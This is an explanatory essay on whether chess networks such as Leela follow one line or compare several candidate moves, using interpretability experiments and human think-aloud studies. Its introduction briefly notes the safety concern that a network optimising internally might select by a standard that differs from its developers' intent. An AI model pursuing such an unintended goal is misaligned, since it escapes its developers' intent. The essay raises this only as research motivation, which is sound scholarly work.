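# Does a trained network follow one line or compare several? Evidence from chess players and from network internals

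## Lines, candidate moves and the networks that choose them

Lookahead means choosing a move based on the moves that could follow it. Chess players do it, and programmers have written it into chess programs since the 1950s. At least one neural network has learned a form of it without being programmed to. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that a chess network represents future moves and relies on them when it picks the current one. Their experiments followed one sequence of moves in each position, which leaves open whether the network chooses its move using a single continuation (single-line lookahead) or by working out two or more and comparing them (search over alternatives).

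In an unfamiliar situation, a network that compares options can recover when its first idea is bad, whereas a network that follows one continuation depends on its habits to propose the right one. The difference also bears on whether the network optimises internally, meaning that it generates options and selects among them by some standard of its own. Some AI safety researchers worry about this because the standard might differ from the one the developers intended. Jenner was lukewarm on that point in a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper, because the usual safety arguments concern a general-purpose search with an explicit, compact representation of its goal. Jenner thought it quite unlikely that the chess network contains such a search, even if it does compare continuations.

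### A position with four legal moves

Richard Réti published a chess problem with only four pieces in 1921. White has a king on h8 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on a6 and a pawn on h5. Letters label the columns from White's left, and digits number the rows from White's side. A king moves one square in any direction. White's pawn moves up the board and Black's moves down, and either becomes a queen if it reaches the far edge. White moves first and aims only for a draw, because the black pawn has a long head start on the white king.

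A *move* here is one turn by one player, though chess books usually count a pair of turns, one by each player, as one move. White has four legal moves, three with the king and one with the pawn. If a player seriously considers only two of them, king to g7 (written Kg7) and pawn to c7 (written c7), those two are the player's *candidate moves*.

| | Moves, White first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | c7, Kb7, Kg7, Kxc7 | Black takes the pawn and the other pawn outruns White's king: Black wins |
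| B | Kg7, h4, Kf6, Kb6, Ke5, Kxc6, Kf4 | White's king catches the black pawn: draw |
| C | Kg7, h4, Kf6, h3, Ke7, h2, c7, Kb7, Kd7 | Both pawns become queens: draw |

Each row is a *line*, one sequence of future moves by both sides. Lines that split at a choice are *branches*. A splits from B and C at White's first move. B and C share three moves and split at Black's second turn, where Black either goes after the white pawn or advances the black one. White can't control that choice, so Kg7 is safe only if it works in both branches. It does, because the king moves diagonally and gets closer to both pawns at once. A player who had worked out only B would play the right move without knowing that it also works in C. "Comparing alternatives" can therefore mean weighing one's own first moves or checking the opponent's replies, and a player could do either without the other.

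The *principal variation* is the best line for both sides. Here B and C both end in a draw, so either could be the principal variation. Experimenters testing whether a network represents the best future move avoid such ties where they can, so that there is only one best move to look for.

### How a program searches

A conventional chess engine explores branches explicitly. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, set out the method with a small tree: three possible first moves for White, three replies to each, and a score for each of the nine resulting positions, high scores being good for White. Black will answer each first move with the reply that scores lowest. In Shannon's example those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move, which guarantees +1. In symbols, with f(i, j) for the score after first move i and reply j, the program picks the i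 that attains

max over i of ( min over j of f(i, j) ).

Deeper trees alternate between taking the minimum where Black chooses and the maximum where White chooses. Réti's position works the same way if a draw counts as 0 and a loss for White as −1. Both of Black's replies to Kg7 give 0, while c7 leads to −1, so White chooses Kg7.

No program can search every line to the end of a normal game. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one move by each side and 10^120 lines for a whole game. So the program stops early and estimates the value of the position it has reached. Shannon's illustrative formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. Even stopping after three moves by each side would take about a billion evaluations,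 or more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond. Shannon preferred a selective program that follows forceful moves further and skips pointless ones.

A program can skip some replies without affecting its choice of move. Once it finds that the first move is worth +1, it can reject the second as soon as one reply lowers that move's value to −7, without examining the other replies. So even a program that does compare moves may look at very little of the branch it rejects.

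Most modern engines still pair a tree search with an evaluation, though Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, note that the evaluation now usually comes from a small, fast neural network. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero uses a much larger network, which also supplies a *policy*: a probability for each legal move, which steers the search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule. At every position in its tree, the search follows the move with the largest value of

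Q + c · P · √(N_all) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions found so far beyond that move, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of earlier visits to it, and N_all is the total number of visits to all moves in that position. The factor c sets the weight of exploration. The search favors moves that have done well so far, or that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely visited. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search then passes the result back up the path, reversing its sign at each move because what is good for one player is bad for the other. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

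### How a network answers in one pass

The network can still play without the search tree. It receives the position, runs once, and returns a raw score, or *logit*, for every move. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values over all legal moves. A network used this way is called a *policy network*.

Such networks are strong. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent Leela network with 191 million parameters by playing its most probable move. It reached 2374 on the Elo scale of playing strength and solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles. A second method used the same network to evaluate the position after each legal move, then played the move with the best evaluation. This raised the rating to 2466 and the puzzle score to 97.2%, but required about twenty times the computation.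 The second method compares alternatives using ordinary code outside the network. Whether the network itself compares moves is uncertain only for the first method, which chooses a move in a single pass through the network.

A network's move probabilities also don't show whether it compares several moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White can give checkmate at once with the queen. The Leela network in the study gave that move 28.8%, a pawn capture 35.8% and another queen move 26.1%. These figures don't establish that the network was considering three candidate moves, because every policy network spreads probability over the legal moves, even one that has only learned which moves tend to be good in similar-looking positions.

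### Inside Leela

Most of the chess experiments concern an older Leela network, labelled T82, which researchers study with the external tree search switched off. It is a transformer, like today's language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board instead of words or pieces of words. The network receives a description of what stands on each square, from the viewpoint of the player to move, and converts each description into a list of 768 numbers.

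Fifteen layers then revise the 64 lists. In each layer, 24 *attention heads* carry information between squares. Each head gives every square a set of weights that determine how much it takes in from every other square. A second stage processes each square separately. The intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. Information can travel between any two squares in either direction, but it passes through each layer only once. Leela's lookahead therefore has to fit into fifteen layers, whereas a search program can run for an hour.

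Leela's value output gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Its policy output gives a logit for each pair of starting and ending squares, and discards the illegal pairs. Jenner and colleagues point out that each logit depends only on the final activations at those two squares. In Réti's position, the logit for Kg7 depends only on h8 and g7, so any information about the pawns on c6 and h5 that affects this logit must have reached one of those two squares by the last layer. This makes Leela unusually convenient to study, because researchers can look for a future move on the squares it involves.

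The studies differ slightly on the network's size, which Jenner and colleagues put at 109 million parameters and Sandmann and colleagues at about 95 million. The original network also takes the previous seven positions of the game as input. Jenner's team retrained it without them, because an artificially altered position has no history, while Sandmann's team mostly kept the original. Both versions learned their policy from the results of tree searches, so a good move may partly reflect a comparison that another program made during training.

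### Four tools, and what each can establish

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. They record the activations on many positions, label each position with the fact (say, the square where White's second move from now will land), train the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. If the probe is accurate on the test data, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract. Because the probe might compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the network, a careful study also trains one on a network with random weights. For Jenner and colleagues, that control reached 15% accuracy, against 92% on the trained network. Even a perfectly accurate probe cannot show that the network uses the information.

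*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses information present in its activations. If Black's pawn in Réti's position is moved from h5 to h4, Kg7 no longer saves White. An experimenter runs the network on this altered position and stores the activations, then runs it on the original position, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with the stored ones and letting the rest of the run proceed as normal. If the probability of Kg7 collapses, later layers were using something at that square that differs between the two positions. The choice of alteration strongly affects what the experiment can find, because a crude one disturbs everything. Jenner's team therefore searched automatically for small changes that overturned Leela's choice but barely affected a much weaker network, hoping to isolate whatever the weaker one lacked.

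*Ablation*, unlike patching, needs no second position. The experimenter removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and observes how the output changes. The component can be a whole attention head or a single attention weight, which controls how much one square draws on another. Like patching, ablation tests whether the network uses something, but it is less precise because the component may have other functions and because the later layers now receive input unlike anything in training. A large effect is more informative when removing comparable components has little effect, so Jenner and colleagues compared the effect of deleting one attention weight with that of deleting the other 4,095 in the same head.

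The *logit lens* shows which move the network would choose if it stopped early, by passing a middle layer's activations through the output stage that normally receives only the last layer's. The technique comes from work on language models and did not fit Leela directly, because Leela rescales its activations after every step. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero while keeping the rescaling. The lens can show that a preference is present at a given layer, but not that later layers use it. It also gives only the first move, so a preference for Kg7 at layer 10 does not show which black replies, if any, contributed to it.

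### Measuring an effect in log odds

Researchers usually report the effects of patching and ablation experiments in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the move in question. One of the interventions by Jenner and colleagues lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A move that starts at 50% has odds of 0.5/0.5 = 1 and therefore log odds of 0. Subtracting 1.88 gives log odds of −1.88. The new odds are e^(−1.88), about 0.153, and the new probability is 0.153/1.153, or about 13%.

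The same drop in log odds lowers a move that starts at 99% only to about 94%, and the network would still play it. So a large average effect in log odds does not by itself mean that the network's choice changed.

Log odds also combine a move's own logit with those of its rivals, which a test for comparison needs to keep separate. Under the softmax, the log odds of a move equal its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(logit) over all the other legal moves. They fall if the move's own logit falls, or if it stays the same while a rival's rises. An experimenter has to look at the individual logits to tell which happened.

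## What one line and several branches would each predict

Researchers have reported look-ahead, planning and "branch awareness" in trained networks, but these terms have different meanings. Jenner and colleagues reserve *search* for a network that compares several lines of play, so they claim only look-ahead for Leela. Jenner's blog post about that work describes a network with look-ahead but no search. It would examine one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, switch to some "safe" move without working out where that move led.

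In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Jenner also described two possible algorithms, both consistent with the experiments on Leela. The network might start from a checkmate that could come later and choose a move that prepares it, or it might go through its possible first moves and judge each one by the best follow-up.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They accept signs that the network avoids or improves bad plans as evidence of evaluation. A network that only ever had one plan, and repaired it whenever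 the plan ran into a wall, would meet this definition of planning.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) describes a good planner as "branch-aware", meaning that it keeps several futures "alive" and compares them before committing to one. The paper's test is weaker than this description, because it measures whether a language model's internal states carry more information about a correct path the model didn't take than about an incorrect one. A model could pass this test by storing both correct paths without ever comparing them.

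The definitions give different results for two kinds of network. The first examines one line, rejects it and falls back on a safe move. Bush and colleagues could call that planning, while Jenner and colleagues would not call it search. The second works out two lines but never sets one against the other. It would pass the test that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use but would not fit their description. Whether Jenner and colleagues would call it search depends on what "compare" means.

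Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, distinguishes between holding information about a possible future, computing that future and using it to choose, each of which needs its own evidence. Deliberation, in Sion's sense, involves examining the outcomes of several options, evaluating them and choosing by comparing them. Sion also warns that an experimenter can sometimes read an unchosen option from the activations by elimination. If there are only two options, activations that reveal which one the network will choose also reveal the other.

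### Four hypotheses

A network's choice of move can't show on its own whether the network followed one line or compared several. Sion notes that an agent that turns left at a junction may have weighed both paths, repeated a stored response or applied a local rule. For a chess network, four hypotheses cover most of the possibilities. Réti's position, where Kg7 draws and c7 loses, shows how they differ.

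Under hypothesis 0, the network has only rules of thumb about the present position. "Bring the king closer to the pawns" would favor Kg7, and "push a pawn that is near promotion" would favor c7. The network adds up these preferences without representing what happens next.

Under hypothesis 1, the network follows one line. It might work out one of the drawing lines that begin with Kg7, and thereby raise the logit for Kg7. The logits of the other three legal moves would still come from rules of thumb.

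Hypothesis 2 is that the network works out several lines separately. The draw after Kg7 raises the logit of Kg7, and the loss after c7 lowers the logit of c7, but neither result affects the other move's logit. The two results are combined only when the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Leela's design suits this because each logit depends on just two squares. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found an attention head that appears to handle two rival branches independently.

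Hypothesis 3 is that the network compares lines before the output, so that the loss after c7 also affects the logit of Kg7. It could work out both lines in parallel, in the same layers, and then compare the results. It could also work out c7 first, find that Black wins, and only then work out Kg7.

There is a good case that hypothesis 2 describes search. Shannon's program, without pruning, scores each first move separately and compares the scores only at the end, when it takes the maximum. The softmax makes much the same comparison, since the highest logit gets the highest probability. If Shannon's program searches, it seems odd not to say the same of a network that differs only in its last step.

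The objection to counting the softmax as a comparison is that every policy network has one, even a network that runs entirely on rules of thumb, so its presence doesn't show that the network has learned to compare moves. A network that compares moves only at the softmax also can't use what it finds about one move to decide how much computation to give another, and search is practical in chess because it saves computation this way. If the softmax does count, hypothesis 2 is a minimal form of search over alternatives. Experiments can distinguish hypothesis 2 from hypothesis 3 whether or not we call it search.

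### The cross-effect table

Suppose a position has three first moves, A, B and C, and each leads to a single line. The lines end in positions worth 3, 2 and 0 points to the player. An experimenter makes one of these final positions worse by 3 points, perhaps by adding a defender that stops a checkmate, and leaves the other lines unchanged. The *cross-effect table* records how much each first move's logit changes.

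The numbers below are invented, and they come from very simple rules:

- The one-line network follows A and sets A's logit to the value at the end of that line. B and C have fixed logits of 1 and 0 from rules of thumb.
- With separate lines, each logit equals the value of the move's own line.
- The network that compares in parallel sets each logit to the move's value minus the value of its best rival. A therefore starts at 3 − 2 = 1.
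- The network that compares in turn works out A first and goes on to the next move only if the value it finds is below 1. Until it reaches B and C, they keep their rule-of-thumb logits of 1 and 0.

Each cell gives the changes in the logits of A, B and C, in that order.

| Change to the outcomes | One line | Separate lines | Compared in parallel | Compared in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worse by 3 | −3, 0, 0 | −3, 0, 0 | −3, +3, +1 | −3, +1, 0 |
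| B worse by 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −3, 0 | +2, −3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C worse by 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −3 | 0, 0, −3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B worse by 3, when A is already worse | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −3, 0 | +2, −3, +2 | 0, −3, 0 |

In the one-line network, only the outcome of A matters. With separate lines, the first three rows have entries only on the diagonal, where a move's own outcome changes its own logit. Comparing lines in parallel adds entries off the diagonal, where one move's outcome changes another move's logit. A network with only rules of thumb would ideally show zeros everywhere, unless the experimenter's change triggered one of the rules.

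The network that examines moves one at a time is harder to recognize. As long as A looks good, it never reaches B, so making B worse has no effect. The last row identifies it, because B's outcome matters once A fails.

The one-line network also switches moves when A fails. Its logits go from 3, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 0, so it plays B. But it has not computed where B leads, and making B's outcome worse does not change the logits. A switch from A to B is therefore weak evidence that a network compares branches. The move can even change while the computed line stays the same. Sandmann and colleagues found that a preference for safe play in Leela's late layers can override a correct line.

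An off-diagonal zero doesn't rule out comparison either. In the parallel network, making C worse doesn't change the logits of A and B, because C was already the weakest move. If the experimenter made C better by 5, the logits of A and B would fall by 3 and 2. So a fair test has to improve weak lines as well as worsen good ones.

Jenner told Filan about an informal trial on a few puzzles with two winning first moves. Interfering with one of the moves left Leela's evaluation of the position high. Interfering with both had a larger effect than the two separate effects added together, and Leela no longer evaluated the position as winning. Taking the maximum of the two lines' values would produce the same pattern. If each line is worth 1, spoiling one leaves the maximum at 1, and spoiling both lowers it to 0.

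This is the most direct evidence of comparison in Leela's value output, but it is only suggestive. The team didn't find an easy way to collect many suitable puzzles and never ran the full experiment. The trial also measured the evaluation rather than the move logits. The evaluation could reflect that at least one win exists even if the network chooses its move by following a single line.

### How probabilities imitate comparison

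Take two moves with equal logits, so that each has a probability of 50%. If an intervention lowers B's logit by 1, the probability of A becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73.

A has gone from 50% to 73%, and its log odds have risen from 0 to 1, although its own logit hasn't moved. So B would seem to affect A even in a network with completely separate lines. The existing evidence from chess has this problem. Cruz found that interfering with one of two nearly equal lines often raises the log odds of the other's first move, but normalization alone could produce this rise.

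Reading the logits directly removes most of the problem, but not all of it. The softmax gives the same probabilities when the same number is added to every logit, so training on the probabilities does not fix the logits' overall level. If a network raised all its logits whenever the position looked promising, spoiling A would also lower the logits for B and C. The cross-effect table would then have off-diagonal entries even if the network compared nothing.

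We can avoid this problem by checking whether the difference between the logits of the rival moves B and C changes when A's outcome changes. It stays the same in the one-line network and in the network with separate lines, but grows from 2 to 4 in the parallel network above. The table needs three moves because with only two, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits of A and B, so a fall in A's logit has the same effect as an equal rise in B's.

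This check would miss some comparisons. For example, a network might subtract the average value of all three lines from each logit. Every entry in the first three rows would then be filled, but the probabilities would be exactly the same as for separate lines. Missing such a comparison seems to matter little, since it doesn't affect the choice of move.

### One line at a time, but not always the same one

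A network may follow different lines in different positions, and averaging can make it look as if it follows several in each one. Suppose an experimenter tests 100 positions, labeling an engine's preferred first move A and its second choice B. The network follows only the line starting with A in 50 positions and only the line starting with B in the other 50. If spoiling the line it follows lowers the move's score by 3 points, and spoiling the other line has no effect, then spoiling either line lowers the score by an average of 1.5 points across the 100 positions.

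| Change to the outcomes | Average change in A's logit | Average change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|
| A worse by 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| B worse by 3 | 0 | −1.5 |

This is the pattern for separate lines at half the size, although both outcomes never matter in the same position. To detect such a mixture, the experimenter has to fill in the whole table for each position and count the positions where both effects occur. The count is 0 out of 100 for the mixture and 100 out of 100 for separate lines. This is practical with networks because a network with fixed weights gives the same logits every time it receives the same position, whereas a human player would remember the previous attempt.

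Results are likely to vary from puzzle to puzzle. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect even after careful filtering, while in others a small intervention made the best move far less likely. An average over such puzzles describes few of them well. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work on language models. Their method describes average behavior and doesn't interpret individual prompts, so it can't show how many paths a model holds in any one case.

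### Shortcuts that look like comparison

A network could also learn a rule such as "if there is no quick checkmate, make a safe move." Spoiling the checkmate after A would then raise the logit of a safe move B. This would produce a nonzero entry off the diagonal, even though the network never worked out a line for B. Changing the outcome of B would reveal this shortcut, because the rule does not depend on that outcome.

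More elaborate shortcuts are harder to detect. A reader who commented on Jenner's blog post argued that Leela might recognize patterns several moves long without looking ahead at all. In one example, a knight move to g6 often wins when the black king is on h8, another white piece controls g8, and a rook is ready to move to the h-file. The network could learn this pattern and then learn its exceptions one by one, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would need information about h4, where the rook would land, and erasing that information would hurt its play. The experiments on future squares would therefore give the same result as for a network that really follows the moves.

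Patterns could look like comparison in the same way. Leela was trained on moves from tree searches, so it could have learned which of two familiar attacks usually works better when both are available. Spoiling either attack would then change both logits in the direction that comparison would predict.

The difference should appear in combinations that were missing from training. A network that follows the moves can detect that a piece blocks a checkmate even if no training example showed that piece doing so, whereas a network that relies on stored patterns can't. The reader proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, while leaving one type of attack out of only the checkmate examples. If the network looks ahead, it should still predict checkmates that use that attack by following its own moves to the end.

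Jenner doubted that the boundary between a pattern and a general method was so sharp. A pattern may apply to one square, a whole file, or every checkmate by a rook, and the broader it is, the harder it is to distinguish from a general method. Jenner also expected that if the omitted type of checkmate was narrow, the proposed network would predict the missing checkmates whatever method it used, because both outputs would share most of their computation. That seems right, so no single table can completely rule out shortcuts, but a table that holds up across unfamiliar combinations would make them much less plausible.

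It can also be hard to design an experiment that changes only one line, because lines often share pieces and squares. In Réti's position, for example, moving Black's pawn from h5 to h4 spoils both of the drawing lines that begin with Kg7. And if competing lines suppress each other until only one remains, an experimenter who examines only the late layers will find that line and miss the earlier competition.

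### What a fixed number of layers allows

Leela's fifteen layers might seem too few to work out several lines. A recent mathematical result suggests otherwise. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied path-finding on a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. The prompt lists all the links, and the network has to write a path to a target, one point at a time. For any number of layers k from 3 upward, they proved that a transformer exists that can check, before each step, whether a neighboring point leads to the target within

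1 + 2^(k − 3)

steps in total. With three layers the horizon is 2 steps, with six it is 9, and with fifteen it is 4,097.

The first layer of the construction copies the endpoints of each link to where later layers can use them. The second records which points lie one step from each endpoint. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the range. For example, if every point has a record of the points it can reach in four steps, combining those points' records shows what it can reach in eight. The last layer checks all the unvisited neighbors of the current point at once to find which are close enough to the target, so examining more neighbors takes no extra layers.

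Chess is much harder than this. In the proof, the prompt lists the whole graph, and the network's width grows with the number of points. A chess network receives one position and would have to generate the later ones itself. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist. Ma and Sojoudi proved that training can find them for a two-layer network with a fixed first layer and specially chosen training data, but not for the deeper networks.

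The most important difference for this question is that the check has a yes-or-no answer. If several neighbors are close enough to the target, the network takes the first in a fixed order, even if another is closer. The task involves no opponent and no values to compare. So the result removes one argument against a network following several branches in a single pass, but it gives no evidence that a chess network compares them.

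Depth is a more serious limit on comparing moves one after another. If working out one line takes ten layers, a network with fifteen has too few left to reject that line and work out a second from the beginning. In Leela, Jenner and colleagues found that the landing square of the player's next move after the present one is important around layers 10 and 11, and that the landing square of the present move dominates after layer 12. That leaves few layers for a new line, although the network could have prepared a second one earlier.

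Working out lines in parallel avoids this difficulty. Another reader of Jenner's post suggested that a network able to follow one line should be able to follow several at once, because networks tend to have more computing power than they need. If that is right, separate lines and parallel comparison are both more likely in Leela than sequential comparison.

Other networks can compute for longer. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied runs its three layers three times before each action and carries its internal state forward, which gives it more opportunity to reject one route and try another. The network in Ma and Sojoudi's proof can also try branches in turn, but it does so in its written output. When it reaches a dead end, it writes down the previous point and continues from there, so each new attempt gets a fresh pass through all the layers.

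## Counting candidate moves from what chess players say

A chess player's move, like a network's, does not show how many other moves the player examined, but people can describe their thinking. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, de Groot (1965) analyzed transcripts of players who thought aloud while choosing a move. The book is the English edition of his 1946 Dutch dissertation. Most of the sessions took place between 1938 and 1943, when de Groot was a psychology student and an active international player.

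Six of the players were grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. The others were four masters, two Dutch women's champions and ten club players, five of whom were strong enough to count as experts. Some took part on the ships carrying chess teams to and from a 1939 tournament in Buenos Aires.

Each player turned away while the experimenter set up a position from a real game, then chose a move as if in a tournament. The experimenter asked players to say every thought aloud, including ideas that later turned out to be wrong. The experimenter had no tape recorder, so wrote everything down by hand, and asked what the player was thinking during long silences. A session ended only when the player moved a piece, because many players announced a decision and then went on thinking.

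Nineteen players saw position A, where White can win by capturing a knight with a bishop. Weaker players often didn't mention this move because it gives up a strong attacking piece. Six players saw position B, where Black has no clear solution and needs a long-term plan, and five saw position C, a complicated tactical position. Fourteen other positions went to one player each.

### From talk to numbers

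De Groot turned each transcript into a string of letters, one letter for each first move. He added a letter whenever the player took up a different first move or made a fresh start on the same one. A return to the same move counted as a fresh start only if it followed a pause, a general remark or a change in the player's view of the position. Moves that came up only in passing, while the player was getting to know the position, didn't count.

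One club player's sixteen minutes with position A became

c c c f l c e f e e,

after which the player chose e. That is ten starts, but only four different first moves. The averages for all the positions show the same gap:

| Position | Transcripts | Legal moves | Different first moves, all players together | Different first moves per player | Starts per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 56 | 22 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
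| B | 6 | 35 | 10 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| B, at Black's next turn | 5 | 40 | 9 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| C | 5 | 37 | 10 | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| Others | 11 | varies | varies | 4.0 | 8.3 |

A player typically started analyzing about nine times, across four or five candidate moves. In position A, 34 of the 56 legal moves were not candidates for any of the 19 players.

The number of first moves one player considers can vary widely between positions, which the averages don't show. Nico Cortlever, a Dutch master, considered eleven in position A, more than anyone else, but only one in another position, on which he spent three minutes.

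### Progressive deepening

In nearly half of their starts, players returned to a first move they had already examined. De Groot called this *progressive deepening*. The player either follows the earlier line further or tries a different line after the same first move.

Cortlever's session with position B, for example, contained fourteen starts on seven first moves. Cortlever considered one rook move five times before playing it. At first, a reply by White's rook looked annoying. The second time, Cortlever noticed that Black could answer that reply by taking a pawn. The fourth time, Cortlever followed a different line, an attack near the edge of the board at least seven moves long, and concluded, "Maybe not so crazy."

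De Groot divided the longer sessions into four stages. The player gets to know the position, tries a few sample lines, investigates the promising ones properly, and finally looks for proof that the favorite move is right. The player wants more evidence at each stage. Early on, the player may set a move aside after one bad sample line, but that isn't enough to reject it for good, so the move may well return later. Setting a move aside quickly also saves effort, because the player may find a better one and never need to calculate the first in full.

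The number of candidates therefore measures how many different moves a player considered, while the number of starts measures how many times the player began examining a move. A player who examines two moves five times each has two candidates and ten starts.

Neither number shows whether the player compared the candidates. According to de Groot, players spent most of a session judging each line against a rough expectation of what the position should yield, and compared the results of different moves mainly near the end. If nothing met the expectation, they lowered it, and they often returned to the move that had come closest. This is quite similar to the cross-effect table's network that compares moves in turn, where the outcome of B starts to matter once A has failed.

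In position A, 18 of the 19 players chose the move they had examined last, as we would expect if they stopped once they found a good enough move. In position B, three of the six players chose a different move from the one they had examined last, and players argued more often than in position A that the other moves were no better. But a player who has compared all the moves may also return to the favorite for a final check, so choosing the last move examined is weak evidence against comparison.

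### Coding a transcript as a graph

A string of first moves leaves out the moves that follow them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose *Human Problem Solving* (1972) treated thinking as a search through possible states, included those later moves in a *problem behavior graph*. Each point is a position the player imagines, and each link is a move. The graph grows to the right as the player follows a line. When the player goes back to an earlier position, the graph continues on a new row below, so the rows from top to bottom show the order of the search.

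Suppose a player faces Réti's position with White and says the following (I have invented the words, but the lines are the ones given earlier):

1. "His pawn is miles ahead. Maybe just run after it, Kg7."
2. "Or c7. Then Kb7, and he wins my pawn. No."
3. "Kg7, h4, Kf6, h3. Too slow."
4. "Kh7 is even slower."
5. "Kg7 again, h4, Kf6, Kb6, Ke5, Kxc6, Kf4. I catch the pawn."
6. "Or h3 there, Ke7, h2, c7, Kb7, Kd7. We both get a queen."

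The player then moves the king to g7. Leaving out the opening remark as orientation, a coder would draw five rows:

| Row | Starts from | Moves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The position on the board | c7, Kb7 | Bad |
| 2 | The position on the board | Kg7, h4, Kf6, h3 | Bad |
| 3 | The position on the board | Kh7 | Bad |
| 4 | The position on the board | Kg7, h4, Kf6, Kb6, Ke5, Kxc6, Kf4 | Good |
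| 5 | The position after Kf6 | h3, Ke7, h2, c7, Kb7, Kd7 | Good |

A strict coder might count a first move only if the player gives at least one reply to it, and a start only if the player goes back to the position on the board. Rows 1, 2 and 4 qualify, which makes three starts on two candidate moves. A generous coder might count every first move the player mentions, including the one in the opening remark, and count each new branch as a start wherever it splits off. That makes six starts on three candidate moves. The total amount of search also depends on what is counted. The player names 21 moves but reaches only 16 different positions, because some moves are repeats.

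Real transcripts raise the same difficulties. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) prints one from a Swiss expert who looked at position A for thirteen minutes. The expert began by saying that a knight move was the first that came to mind, and promised to check it later. The coding gives twelve episodes and eight first moves, but the eight don't include the knight move because it came up during orientation. One episode has no first move because the expert was only checking whether Black threatened to take a pawn. In *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, Campitelli (2003) scored four players' transcripts once with problem behavior graphs and once with what the thesis calls exploration trees, and reported the results separately.

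The choice of rule probably explains much of the difference between de Groot's results and those of a recent study, *Thinking Aloud Indicators in Chess Players' Complex Problem-Solving in a Three-Move Experiment* (Przewoźnik and Biela, 2024). Przewoźnik and Biela gave one complicated position to 16 strong Polish players, eight women and eight men, with an average rating of 2229. Each player made three moves in a row, and the experimenter replied for Black. The transcripts filled 200 pages, and the study took nine indicators from them, including the number of starts, the number of different first moves, the total number of moves mentioned, the longest line and the thinking time.

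Before the first move, these players averaged 59 starts, more than six times as many as de Groot's players, but only 5.25 different first moves. Part of the difference in starts may come from how they were counted. In Przewoźnik and Biela's worked example, each new branch gets its own letter even if it shares several moves with the one before, and one player reaches more than 25 starts on three first moves. The position may also have demanded more calculation. The number of candidates hardly differed between the studies, so it seems safer to compare than the number of starts.

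The counts also depend on which move the player is choosing. The same players averaged 13.5 starts and 1.9 different first moves before their second move, and 9.9 starts and 2.1 different first moves before their third. Przewoźnik and Biela think the players had formed most of their strategy before making their first move. If so, a transcript that begins in the middle of a game would miss candidates the player had examined a turn or two earlier.

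### Do stronger players search more?

De Groot found that grandmasters did not calculate further ahead than experts, though he had expected them to. He compared five players from each group, all on position A. Gobet repeated the experiment in 1986 with 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels. He used a tape recorder and set a limit of 30 minutes.

| Group | Different first moves | Starts | Moves or positions mentioned | Longest line, in moves |
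|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot: grandmasters | 4.2 | 6.6 | 35.0 | 6.8 |
| De Groot: experts | 3.4 | 6.4 | 30.8 | 6.6 |
| Gobet: masters | 3.2 | 9.2 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Gobet: experts | 4.8 | 10.6 | 58.3 | 8.9 |
| Gobet: class A | 6.5 | 12.4 | 56.8 | 9.0 |
| Gobet: class B | 4.8 | 8.6 | 33.9 | 6.1 |

The grandmasters and experts in the first two rows differed far more in the moves they chose than in these counts. Four of the five grandmasters played the winning capture, and none of the experts did. De Groot attributed the difference to experience, which led the grandmasters to the right moves and let them judge the resulting positions more accurately.

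Other writers have often turned this into a claim that experts and novices search alike. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) pointed out in *Expert and "Novice" Problem Solving Strategies in Chess* that de Groot compared the best players in the world with very good ones. When they gave the same problem to a wider range of players, they found clear differences in search. The psychologist Dennis Holding had also objected that the original experiment, with five players in each group, could easily have missed a real difference.

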